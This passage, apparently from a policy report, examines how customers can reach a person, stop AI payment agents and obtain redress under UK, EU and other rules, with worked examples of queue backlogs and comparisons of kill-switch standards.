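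In May 2025, Klarna's chief executive said that the company had focused too much on cost and that quality had suffered. Klarna began recruiting people again so that customers could always reach a person. It also kept using its automated assistant, which it estimated that November was doing the work of 853 staff. The recruiting is better evidence that customers need an alternative to the assistant than that the assistant had failed at routine questions.

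The Commonwealth Bank of Australia reversed itself faster. In July 2025, it announced 45 customer service job cuts after introducing a voice bot, which it said had reduced calls by 2,000 a week. The Finance Sector Union replied that calls were rising, and that the bank was offering staff overtime and asking team leaders to answer phones. In August, the bank admitted that its assessment had been wrong and the jobs were not redundant.

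The union had an interest in the outcome, and the dispute concerned a small part of a large workforce. Even so, the mistake is consistent with bots handling the easy contacts and leaving the hard ones to staff. A bot can remove 2,000 calls a week and still leave more work than the remaining staff can do, especially if the calls that reach them take longer or the total number of calls is growing.

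### What automation does better

When the customer in the running example tries to stop the agent at 22:17, a machine is usually better than a person. It can suspend a credential in a second, at any hour, for thousands of people at once. Waiting for a person would let more payments go out. The customer needs a person's judgement later, when the bank claims that they consented to the £360 that has already gone.

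Automated assistants can also help customers in more languages. Klarna's worked in more than 35, which few call centres could offer overnight. Some people prefer typing to a machine about a debt or a mistake that embarrasses them.

AI can help staff as well as replace them. Brynjolfsson, Li and Raymond (2025), in *Generative AI at Work*, followed 5,172 customer support workers at a business software company as it gradually gave them an AI assistant that suggested replies. With the assistant, workers resolved 15% more issues per hour on average, and customers were less likely to ask for a manager. New workers gained the most, while the most experienced became slightly faster but did slightly worse work. Unlike a containment target, this arrangement raises the number of customers a person can help. The study covered technical support, so it is weak evidence about disputes over who should bear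 a loss.

Consumers report worse results when they use AI for customer service than when they use it for other things. In 2025, Qualtrics, which sells software for measuring customer experience, surveyed more than 20,000 people in 14 countries. Nearly one in five of those who had used AI for customer service said they got no benefit from it, almost four times the rate for AI in general. The survey did not test whether they would have done better with a call centre.

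An early wrong answer can also make the employee's job harder. Debt advisers told Mills they had to correct false information that clients had first got from a general-purpose AI tool. Mills notes that misinformation can keep influencing people's decisions even after someone corrects it. A chatbot that tries five answers before handing over to an employee may therefore leave the customer believing something false, such as that an instant payment can be recalled the next morning.

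In the survey for the Mills Review, 24% said that nothing would encourage them to use AI for everyday finances. Those who saw no benefit or could not be persuaded were generally older and on lower incomes. Mills wants firms to keep other routes open for people who need them because of disability, language, low confidence or vulnerability. Even the 31% of consumers he describes as confident with AI but aware of its limits expect to be able to reach a person.

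### Which rules give a customer a person?

Customers of autonomous financial agents have no general right to human help in Britain, the EU or the United States, only narrower rights, most of them created for chatbots, loans or stolen cards.

| Rule | When the customer can insist on a person | Limit on the wait | Status in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU distance contracts directive | Before buying a financial service online, and in some cases afterwards | None | Applies since 19 June 2026 |
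| EU consumer credit directive | After an automated assessment of whether they can afford a loan | None | Applies since 20 November 2026 |
| EU Payment Services Regulation | To report loss, theft or misuse, or to unblock a card or other means of payment | None, but staff must be available at least in business hours | Awaiting Parliament's vote |
| EU and UK data protection law | After a significant decision made without meaningful human involvement | Normally a month in the EU | In force; UK rules changed in February 2026 |
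| UK Consumer Duty | No express right | None fixed | In force |
| Spanish customer service law | On request, at companies the law covers | Three minutes for 95% of calls | Companies have until late December 2026 to adapt |

The distance contracts directive comes closest to a right to bypass a chatbot. According to a European Parliament summary, a consumer dealing with a chatbot or robo-adviser can request human intervention to understand how the contract would affect their finances. Arthur Cox's *Distance marketing reforms key changes and Irish state of play* shows that this is mainly a right to an explanation before buying. EU Monitor's *Directive 2023/2673* (2023) gives the directive's dates.

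Ireland signed its version of the rules into law on 3 July 2026, two weeks after the EU's starting date. According to Mason Hayes & Curran's *New rights for financial services consumers introduced* (2026), the right to human help also applies in certain cases after the contract has begun. The law firm advises companies to give chatbot users a clear way to reach a live representative and to train those representatives.

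The right to human help works poorly when an agent buys on its own. If the agent opens a savings account at 03:00, it has no reason to ask for a person, and the contract already exists by the time the customer reads about the account. The customer then has to rely on the narrower right that applies after the contract is made. A subscription to the agent itself may not count as a financial service if the provider is a technology company.

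The right is stronger for loans. If a lender assesses someone's creditworthiness automatically, that person can obtain an explanation, give their point of view and ask the lender to review both the assessment and the decision. This would help if the lender's software rejected an application that the customer's agent had filled in wrongly, but the right to a review doesn't cover the agent's decision to apply.

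#### The new EU payment rules

The European Parliament's *Payment services deal* announced that payment customers must have access to human support and "not only chatbots". The agreed text, which the Council of the EU (2026) circulated in April, is narrower. It requires payment companies to provide free human support for reporting the loss, theft or unauthorised use of a card or other means of payment, and for requests to unblock one. The support must be in an official language of the country where the company provides the service, and the company may restrict it to business hours.

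When an agent misreads a bill, the customer's access to a person may therefore depend on the question in dispute, which is whether they authorised the payment. They can report an unauthorised payment to a person, but if the bank believes they consented, it can treat the call as an ordinary complaint, for which the text requires a reply but not a conversation. A technology company that doesn't issue a means of payment would not have this duty.

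Other parts of the text may be more useful. The bank must give customers a way to report misuse at any hour, which may be an automated service, and after a report it must prevent all further use of the card or credential. If the bank doesn't provide a suitable way to report misuse, the customer bears none of the resulting loss unless they acted fraudulently. Before concluding that a customer authorised a disputed payment, the bank must invite them to explain what happened and take the explanation into account, though the text doesn't require a person to read it.

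Under the text, banks must also support customers who need help to prove their identity, including disabled and older people and those with few digital skills. They can't insist on a smartphone unless the customer has agreed to an app-only service. That exception matters because it applies to the customers who lose every route to their bank when they lose their phone.

None of this is due to apply before late 2028. The Paypers reports that the Council adopted its position on 29 October and that Parliament could still amend or reject it, though only with an absolute majority of its members.

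#### Data protection

When a company makes a decision by automated means alone and it has legal or similarly significant effects on a person, that person can usually obtain human intervention, give their view and contest the result in the EU and the UK. The UK's Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 gave companies more freedom to make such decisions but kept these safeguards.

One £180 payment may not be significant enough to qualify. A fault that takes £5,940 and leaves the customer unable to pay rent is more likely to qualify, as is an automated refusal to refund that amount. The customer would still have to show that no person played a meaningful part in the decision.

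Courts look at what the human reviewer actually did. In 2023, the Amsterdam Court of Appeal considered Uber's decisions to cut off drivers whom its systems suspected of fraud. Uber said its staff had reviewed the decisions, but the court found their involvement was little more than symbolic. An employee who can only read a chatbot's refusal back to the customer should fail the same test.

#### Britain, Spain and the United States

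The UK's Consumer Duty requires financial firms to design support that meets their customers' needs and doesn't put unreasonable barriers in their way. Since July 2023, it has applied to products on sale. The FCA expects complaining or leaving to be no harder than buying, so a bank that sells an agent in three taps shouldn't hide its complaints line. The Duty doesn't set a maximum wait or guarantee access to a person, and a customer can't sue a firm for breaching it, although the Ombudsman can take a breach into account. An agent provider that the FCA doesn't regulate has no such duty.

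General consumer law also applies to those providers. Under the CMA's *Complying with consumer law when using AI agents* (2026), a business is responsible for its AI agent as it would be for an employee, even if another company built the agent. If the agent handles refunds, someone with suitable experience should regularly review its conversations with customers and check that it applied the right time limits and amounts. The business must fix problems quickly, especially when they affect many people or vulnerable customers. Breaking consumer law can cost it up to 10% of its worldwide turnover.

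The human in this guidance works for the business and checks the agent, and customers have no right to speak to them. A reviewer who read 50 refund refusals could still notice something no single customer would know, such as that all of them involved the same misread bill. But the reviewer might check a different 50, and a customer with an unusual case would still be talking to the agent. The regulators' later joint statement, of 30 October, doesn't appear to give customers a right to speak to a person. The CMA's *Agentic AI and consumers* describes it as an account of how existing legal frameworks apply to agents and how the regulators will work together.

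Spain has gone furthest, with a December 2025 law that bars large companies and providers of basic services, such as energy and telecommunications, from offering only automated customer service. The law also sets a standard for how quickly they answer calls. Banks are subject to separate customer service rules, so the law's effect on a disputed payment will depend on how the two sets of rules interact.

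American customers have no equivalent federal right. The Keep Call Centers in America Act, which two senators introduced in July 2025, would require companies to tell customers when they are dealing with AI and to transfer them to a person in the United States on request. Like the AI AGENT Act, it will lapse in early January unless Congress passes it first.

### A queue of 5,000 people

A right to speak to a person helps little if 5,000 customers use it on the same morning. Agents' mistakes are more likely than human ones to cause such a surge, because one faulty software release can misread the same company's bills for every customer.

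Suppose a bank's staff can handle 120 cases an hour and normally receive 90, which leaves room for 30 more. If a faulty release harms 5,000 customers at once and all of them ask for help, clearing the backlog takes about 167 staffed hours, or two weeks if the phone lines are open 12 hours a day.

If staff take cases in order, they reach the last of the 5,000 after 5,000/120 hours, or about 42 staffed hours, which is three and a half days rather than the whole two weeks. Most of the delay falls on people whose agents worked correctly. During the 167 hours, another 15,000 customers call about ordinary problems and join the back of the queue. These customers, including anyone whose card has been stolen or who has no money for food, wait almost 21 staffed hours on average.

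Small changes in the assumptions make a large difference.

| Situation | Cases at the start | Spare capacity per hour | Staffed hours to clear |
|---|---|---|---|
| Staffing as above | 5,000 | 30 | 167 |
| Bank has cut staff to 100 cases an hour | 5,000 | 10 | 500 |
| People chasing a reply add 15 cases an hour | 5,000 | 15 | 333 |
| Extra staff handle 60 more cases an hour | 5,000 | 90 | 56 |
| Bank corrects 4,750 simple cases itself | 250 | 30 | 8 |

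Before the fault, the bank with fewer staff looks well run. It still answers everyone, and its staff are busy 90% of the time instead of 75%. But once something goes wrong, having one-sixth less capacity triples the time it takes to recover.

Correcting the simple cases together helps most, and automation can do it. If the fault sent 4,750 customers' money to the same wrong account, the bank can find those payments in its records and refund them without waiting for complaints. Staff can then concentrate on the 250 customers whose rent payments bounced or whose records conflict. The bank should also take urgent cases first. If 500 of the original 5,000 customers couldn't buy food or pay rent, staff working only on those cases would finish in just over four hours.

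The figures hold only if nobody gives up. If 2,000 people gave up, the bank would clear the rest in 100 hours, and its average waiting time would fall because it had helped fewer customers.

### Is a right to a person enough?

A customer might discover the misread bill at 22:17 and have an unconditional right to speak to someone at the bank during business hours, which start at 09:00. Without an enforced spending limit or an automated way to stop the agent, the account would be down to £60 by 03:20, and the customer could only report the loss afterwards.

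The effect of adding a limit on waiting times would depend on the period over which the regulator measures it. A bank open 12 hours a day that receives 90 cases an hour handles about 399,000 a year, including the 5,000 from the faulty release. The 20,000 customers who wait during the backlog are about 5% of that total. The bank could come very close to a yearly target of answering 95% of calls within three minutes even if every customer in its worst fortnight waited for hours. A daily target would reveal those delays.

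A bank could also meet any target for answering quickly by hiring people who only pick up the phone and take a message, so the time limit should run until the customer reaches someone who can act. For an agent's payment, that person must be able to suspend the credential, hold payments that haven't left, see the mandate and the original bill, and approve at least a modest refund. They also need permission to disagree with the automated decision, because otherwise they can only repeat the refusal.

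Staffing for surges costs the most. To clear 5,000 cases in 24 staffed hours while still taking normal calls, the bank would need to handle about 298 an hour, two and a half times its usual capacity. Paying that many people to wait for a fault would be wasteful, and customers would pay for it through fees or lower interest. Banks could train staff from other departments to handle disputes for a few days, or share reserve staff with other firms. They could also release new agent software to a few hundred customers first. If 200 customers had received the faulty release instead of 5,000, the usual staff would have cleared the backlog in under seven hours.

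Some firms would respond to a strict duty by withdrawing their agents or restricting them to customers who rarely call. Small providers would find round-the-clock staff especially expensive. These are good reasons to require automated stops and reports at all hours but skilled staff only in the daytime, with an emergency line for customers who can't use the automated route.

It would also help to make firms cover losses caused by slow human help, much as the EU's payment text already frees customers from loss when a bank offers no suitable way to report misuse. If a customer asks for a person at 09:00 on Monday and reaches one at noon on Thursday, the firm would bear any late fees, interest and further payments that a prompt answer would have prevented. The wait would not count against the customer's complaint deadlines. The firm could still choose how many people to employ, but it would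 no longer save money by leaving customers on hold.

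## Who must provide these controls when several companies are involved?

When an agent keeps paying the wrong company, the customer needs someone to stop it, someone to narrow its permissions and someone who must answer a complaint. If the bank supplied the agent, the bank can do all three. Otherwise the customer may need a different company for each, and no British rule yet puts one of them in charge.

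### The misread bill in five arrangements

Mills describes five ways AI could stand between customers and financial firms by 2030. For each, he says who might be liable, but not who could stop the agent or change its permissions. The answers in the middle two columns below are inferred from who runs the agent and who holds the account.

| Who controls the AI | Who can stop the agent | Who can change its permissions | Who might be liable, according to Mills |
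|---|---|---|---|
| Phone system | Phone system company, or the bank for its own account | Phone system company and each financial app | Mainly the financial firm, perhaps with the phone system company |
| AI app | AI company, or the bank for its own account | AI company, and the bank if it enforces limits | Financial firm, with the AI company liable for its own part |
| Bank app | Bank | Bank | Bank |
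| Customer's own agent | Customer, or each bank for its own account | Customer, and each bank that enforces limits | Customer for routing, financial firm for execution |
| Comparison service | Comparison service, or each financial firm for its own product | Comparison service | Comparison service for routing, financial firm for execution |

Routing means choosing where an instruction goes, and execution means carrying it out. The misread bill is a routing error, because the bank sent £180 exactly where the agent instructed. Under the division Mills suggests, a comparison service would be responsible for that error if it ran the agent, but customers who had built the agent themselves would bear the loss. A bank may still owe a refund if the customer never consented to the payment.

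A phone's operating system could offer the most convenient kill switch, since one settings screen might cut the assistant off from every financial app. But if the assistant works by operating the bank's own app, the bank sees the customer's usual phone and login, so it may be unable to block the assistant without locking out the customer too.

AI apps can add another company to the chain. In May 2026, OpenAI announced that customers in the United States could connect their financial accounts to ChatGPT through Plaid, a company that links apps to banks. Someone who wants to end such a connection might go to OpenAI, Plaid or the bank, and deleting the app from a phone may not end it. Knowing how to disconnect will matter more if these connections become able to make payments. Mills estimates that about 9 million UK adults already ask general-purpose AI apps about money.

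Customers who build their own agent have the most freedom but get the least help. If the agent runs on a rented server and they lose the password, the bank may be the only company that can stop the payments. A bank's own agent is the easiest to stop and to complain about, and it is clearest who is responsible for it. But Mills points out that a bank has little incentive to help customers move their money to a competitor. Its agent may therefore offer the narrowest choice of products.

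A comparison service may have arranged contracts with several firms. Stopping its agent prevents further switches but does not cancel the contracts already in place. If the agent switched a customer's insurance last week, for example, the customer has to contact the insurer about that policy.

### Why a stop often works on only one platform

Mills warns that revocation is currently "platform-specific and inconsistent". Britain has no legal definition of an agent's identity and no register of the companies that operate agents. A bank that receives a payment request from an agent may have no standard way to check who is responsible for the agent, or even whether it is an impostor. Payment companies and business software companies are developing separate identity systems to fill this gap, but these don't work together.

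His finding concerns how the market is organised, and he doesn't measure failures or test how quickly different platforms revoke access. The payment methods described earlier support it, though, because customers withdraw card tokens, recurring bank payments and stablecoin allowances in different places. Someone who has used all three must know which method the agent used for each payment, even though people delegate payments so that they don't have to remember such details.

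The way an agent connects to financial firms also affects how far a stop can travel. Mills distinguishes three models.

- In a direct deal, one AI company connects to one financial firm. The two can agree a fast stop, but it covers only that connection.
- A private gateway connects an agent to many firms. It could cut off all of them at once, although customers would depend on the company that runs it.
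- Under an open standard, any qualifying firm can connect on similar terms, so every firm could receive the same stop message. Agreeing the standard takes longer.

Fragmentation also limits what an agent can do. Mills says that a single mandate covering several merchants is either impossible or relies on workarounds without legal standing. A customer who wants an agent to book a flight, a hotel and travel insurance may therefore have to grant three separate permissions and later remember to withdraw each one.

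### What British regulators expect, and what the law requires

Britain's digital regulators set out their position in three steps, starting with the DRCF's *Protecting people and businesses in an agentic economy* (2026), a joint statement of 30 October. Lewis Silkin reports that the regulators want businesses to consider how consumers will know an agent is acting for them, how they give it permission, who is responsible if something goes wrong and how consumers can put things right.

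In a joint letter to ministers on 16 November, the DRCF's regulators said they expected firms to meet the applicable requirements before launching an agent and to contact them early (DRCF, 2026). According to Legal 500, this also applies to businesses considering working with an agent provider, including financial firms and telecoms companies. A bank that plans to accept another company's agent should therefore discuss the division of responsibilities with the regulators before customers start using it.

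The FCA's *Our approach to Agentic AI* (2026) followed on 24 November and comes closest to describing the controls a customer needs. According to The Paypers' report on it, firms should work out how to tell when they are dealing with an agent, what consents are in place, what the agent may do and how customers can get support. They should also consider the liabilities they could take on by accepting an agent's payment instructions. Two banks could reasonably answer these questions differently, so one might make it easy to stop an agent that the other bars.

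None of these three documents creates a new legal duty. The binding duties come mostly from laws that apply with or without AI.

- A company that provides payment services, credit broking or financial advice may need FCA authorisation, even if it calls itself a technology provider.
- A regulated firm and its senior managers remain responsible for meeting its obligations when another company supplies the AI.
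- A bank must let customers report misuse of their account access at any time, under the Payment Services Regulations.
- A business that uses an agent to deal with consumers must comply with consumer law, and must comply with data protection law when it handles personal information.

No British rule specifically requires a bank to act on a stop message from another company's app. But the Consumer Duty requires regulated firms to avoid causing foreseeable harm, and a bank that received such a message and kept paying would struggle to argue that the loss was unforeseeable. Infosecurity Magazine's *Address AI Agent Risks or Face Action, FCA Warns Financial Firms* quotes the FCA as expecting firms to be able to manage an AI system's risks "in real time and in stress situations". If firms breach existing requirements, the FCA can fine them, ban individuals from regulated work or prosecute.

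The CMA can enforce consumer law against technology companies that the FCA doesn't regulate, and since April 2025 it has been able to fine businesses without going to court. According to Slaughter and May's *CMA Announces Three More Consumer Protection Settlements* (2026), the CMA has since opened 20 investigations, imposed about £12 million in fines and obtained almost £2.4 million for consumers. The first eight cases concerned online pricing, and seven settled within about a year. The CMA can evidently act fairly quickly on familiar misconduct, but none of those cases required it to establish why an agent had made a payment. It has named AI products as a new focus.

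### What the FCA found when it looked at firms

The FCA also published examples of good and poor practice on 19 October, drawn from its work with firms during 2026. In one example of good practice, a firm's chatbot used a regularly updated list of signs of vulnerability to identify customers who might need a human adviser. Poor practice included launching automated services without enough testing and excluding vulnerable customers by default, according to The Paypers' *FCA sets out AI good and poor practice for UK firms* (2026). Some firms set up oversight only after launch, or did not adapt their monitoring when their systems changed.

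Failing to update monitoring when a system changes is a particular risk with agents. Suppose a bank monitors an agent that only recommends savings accounts, and an update then lets the agent move the money. The old monitoring might never check whether a payment went out after the agent was stopped. The FCA also expects firms to keep fallback options and to know when they depend on a single AI model. A stop button that relied on the same model as the agent would fail whenever that model failed.

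These examples don't add to a firm's legal duties either. According to Mondaq's *UK FCA Guidance On AI In Financial Services* (2026), the guidance creates no new regulatory expectations and lets each firm decide what is proportionate.

Incident reporting may have more effect. The FCA plans to extend it to significant AI failures and near misses. Suppose a customer's stop command took 15 minutes to work, but no payment was due in that time. The customer would lose nothing and probably wouldn't complain. The same delay could cost thousands of other people money the next day. A near-miss report could reveal the fault before then, if the firm judged it significant enough to report.

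### Muse as a first test

The regulators can now apply these expectations to Meta's Muse, whose British partners include Sainsbury's, Trainline and easyJet. Cyprus Mail reports that Muse has been downloaded more than 10 million times since it launched in the United States in September. Muse fits Mills's AI app arrangement. If it bought the wrong train ticket with a customer's bank card, Meta could stop the agent, the bank could block the card, and the booking would be with Trainline.

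The CMA spoke to Meta in the weeks before the launch, and Meta changed its consumer terms. In LBC's *Regulators issue warnings after UK brands sign up to Meta’s AI assistant*, the CMA's chief executive, Sarah Cardell, said the changes made the terms fairer and that the regulator now had to examine how Muse works in practice. Reviewing the terms first makes sense, because a regulator can read a contract before launch but can learn only from use whether customers find the settings or whether a stop takes effect. The first customers will therefore use Muse before the regulator knows how well these controls work.

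Meta's reporting to the ICO is voluntary, and the FCA named no company in its statement. The FCA did tell people who use agents to find out what protections they have, "if any". That qualifier is probably the most useful part of the warning, because users may have none. Until Muse can connect to British bank accounts, nobody has to decide who would handle a dispute over a payment it makes from such an account.

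### How other countries let customers stop payments

Mills expects no international consensus on AI regulation by 2030 and finds no shared cross-border standard for consumer protection. He describes Singapore's and Australia's approaches to AI as voluntary and the EU's as prescriptive. But a country's payment rules and consumer law may matter more than its AI policy to someone trying to stop an agent. None of the controls in this table was designed for AI agents.

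| Place | What a customer can use | Legal force | Main gap when an agent pays |
|---|---|---|---|
| Singapore | A self-service kill switch and a 24-hour reporting line at the bank | Regulators' guidelines | Blocks the customer's own access as well as the agent's |
| Australia | A control in the banking app that pauses or cancels a PayTo payment agreement | Payment system's rules | Covers only payments made through PayTo |
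| India | Notice 24 hours before many automatic payments, with a chance to refuse | Central bank rules | Doesn't cover payments made outside a recurring mandate |
| EU | An online function for withdrawing from many contracts | Law, since June 2026 | Ends the contract but doesn't stop the agent |
| United States | An order to the bank to stop a recurring transfer | Regulation E | The customer must normally give three business days' notice |

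In Singapore, liability can give a bank a reason to maintain a kill switch. Under guidelines in force since December 2024, a bank that fails to provide the required switch and reporting line is expected to bear the loss from certain phishing scams. That rule wouldn't help the household, because a misread bill isn't phishing. Under a voluntary Singaporean framework published in January 2026, organisations that deploy agents should also plan how to take a faulty one offline.

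Australia's PayTo gives customers more precise control. It records each payment agreement centrally and shows it in the customer's banking app, where the customer can pause or cancel it without asking the company being paid. If an agent provider collected money under its own agreement, the customer could stop that agent without interrupting other payments, such as rent.

Australia also has a stronger procedure for misdirected transfers than Britain, where the duty is to make reasonable efforts to recover the money. Under Australia's voluntary ePayments Code, a customer who reports a mistaken payment within 10 business days can get the money back without the recipient's consent, provided it is still in the recipient's account and the banks agree that the payment was a mistake. The code was written for people who enter or are given the wrong account number, so it may not cover payments where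 an agent makes the same mistake.

The Indian rule would prevent most of the damage from the misread bill. If the agent had to give notice at 22:00 on Monday, the first £180 couldn't leave before 22:00 on Tuesday, and the customer would have a day to refuse it. The delay would make the arrangement useless for an urgent repair, however. In October 2025, India's main payment operator also told payment apps to let customers see all their automatic payment mandates, including those set up in other apps. Of these measures, this comes closest to fixing the inconsistency Mills describes, although it works because the mandates all run on one national system.

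When a customer in the EU withdraws from a contract online, the business must send a confirmation stating the date and time it received the withdrawal. Banks should do the same when a customer stops an agent. The American right to stop payments is older and harder to apply, because it covers transfers that recur at substantially regular intervals and may not cover an agent that pays bills as they arrive. Even when the right applies, three business days' notice is far too long for an agent that pays every ten minutes.

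Data protection authorities have also started to coordinate. In the week Muse launched in Britain, their international forum, the Global Privacy Assembly, adopted a resolution on privacy-protective agentic AI. Malcolm says the ICO co-sponsored it. The Assembly's resolutions don't bind companies, and its members don't normally decide whether a bank must refund a payment, but the resolution could influence how national authorities apply their own laws to the data an agent collects.

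### Competing routes to a common standard

Mills recommends that the FCA consider leading work on a trusted framework for agents, including mandates with a defined scope, limits and a way to revoke them. He offers four ways to build it. The table compares these options with the card networks' existing rules and with a general legal duty to honour a customer's instruction to stop.

| Route | Speed | Coverage | Who could enforce it |
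|---|---|---|---|
| FCA agent protocol | Moderate | Financial firms and agents that connect to them | FCA, for regulated firms |
| Standards within Open Finance | Slow | Savings, investments, insurance and lending as well as payments | FCA, once the rules are in force |
| International principles | Slow | Many countries, in general terms | Nobody directly |
| Protocol across the whole economy | Probably slowest | Finance, energy, telecoms and shopping | Several regulators, perhaps with new powers |
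| Card network rules | Already in use | Payments on that network's cards | The network, by contract |
| Legal duty to honour a stop | Depends on Parliament | Every company the law names | Regulators and courts |

Mills prefers the second route. Open Finance would extend open banking, which lets customers share bank data and start payments through other companies, to products such as pensions and insurance. An industry committee would write the agent standards with help from regulators. He accepts that agents may spread before the standards are ready, so he suggests that the FCA could develop a separate protocol first or alongside them. That seems sensible, because a customer with a faulty payment agent shouldn't have to wait for a pensions standard.

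The FCA has accepted part of this. In October, it said it would work with industry, other regulators and AI companies on a framework for agents' identity, delegated authority, accountability and execution. Revocation isn't one of those four, though it would naturally belong under delegated authority. The FCA also plans an Agentic Policy Sprint, an event for firms and policymakers, but it has not committed to a date by which a stop must work across companies.

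The card networks can move faster because they write their own rules and can exclude companies that break them. But those rules don't cover bank transfers, and customers have no direct say in how the networks enforce them. Banks could also quickly agree on principles among themselves, but these wouldn't bind the phone or AI company that runs the agent.

The market may settle on a standard without any regulator. Mills discusses the Model Context Protocol, an open standard for connecting AI systems to outside tools and data, which Stripe and Square already support. If enough banks adopted it, the rest might have to follow so that agents could reach them. He warns that a bank could technically comply while offering agents as little as possible, and that the protocol lacks strong identity guarantees and clear mandates. Banks also have much less commercial reason to build a good way of stopping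 agents than to let them place orders.

### Would an early standard favour large companies?

Large companies can afford to send staff to standards committees, so the resulting standards may suit the systems those companies already have. A small company with a better way to control agents might then have to rebuild it to fit an inferior design. This is a good reason not to fix every detail of a mandate while the products are changing quickly.

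The lack of a common standard also favours large companies, as Mills notes, because a small firm must deal with every platform's separate requirements. Suppose a bank supports five systems for stopping agents, at £50,000 a year each. That costs £1.25 per customer for a bank with 200,000 customers, and just over a penny for one with 20 million. With a single system, the small bank would pay 25p per customer. A common standard would also reduce the number of connections. Ten agent providers and 40 banks need 400 connections if each pair builds its own, but only 50 if each company builds one to the standard.

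Open banking suggests that a regulator can impose an early standard without protecting incumbents. In 2017, the CMA ordered Britain's nine largest current account providers to adopt common standards and pay for the organisation that developed them. New companies could then connect to all nine in broadly the same way. But the same openness could help technology companies that are larger than any bank. Mills cites the French bank Crédit Mutuel, which called the EU's proposed rules on sharing financial data a Trojan horse for big tech.

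The best compromise is probably to standardise only the stop at first. Companies would need to agree on a common format for the stop notice described earlier and for the bank's reply, but they could still compete over spending limits, alerts and approval screens. A new provider could meet such a standard cheaply, and a regulator could test compliance by sending a stop notice and timing the reply.

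A standard for the stop message wouldn't settle who must answer the complaint. An unregulated agent provider could also ignore the standard unless banks made compliance a condition of access. Binding every provider directly would probably take legislation. The FCA's chief executive, Nikhil Rathi, told MPs in October that the regulator wasn't yet asking for new powers over AI. Legal 500 reports that he also said changing which AI tools the FCA regulates was partly a question for Parliament.
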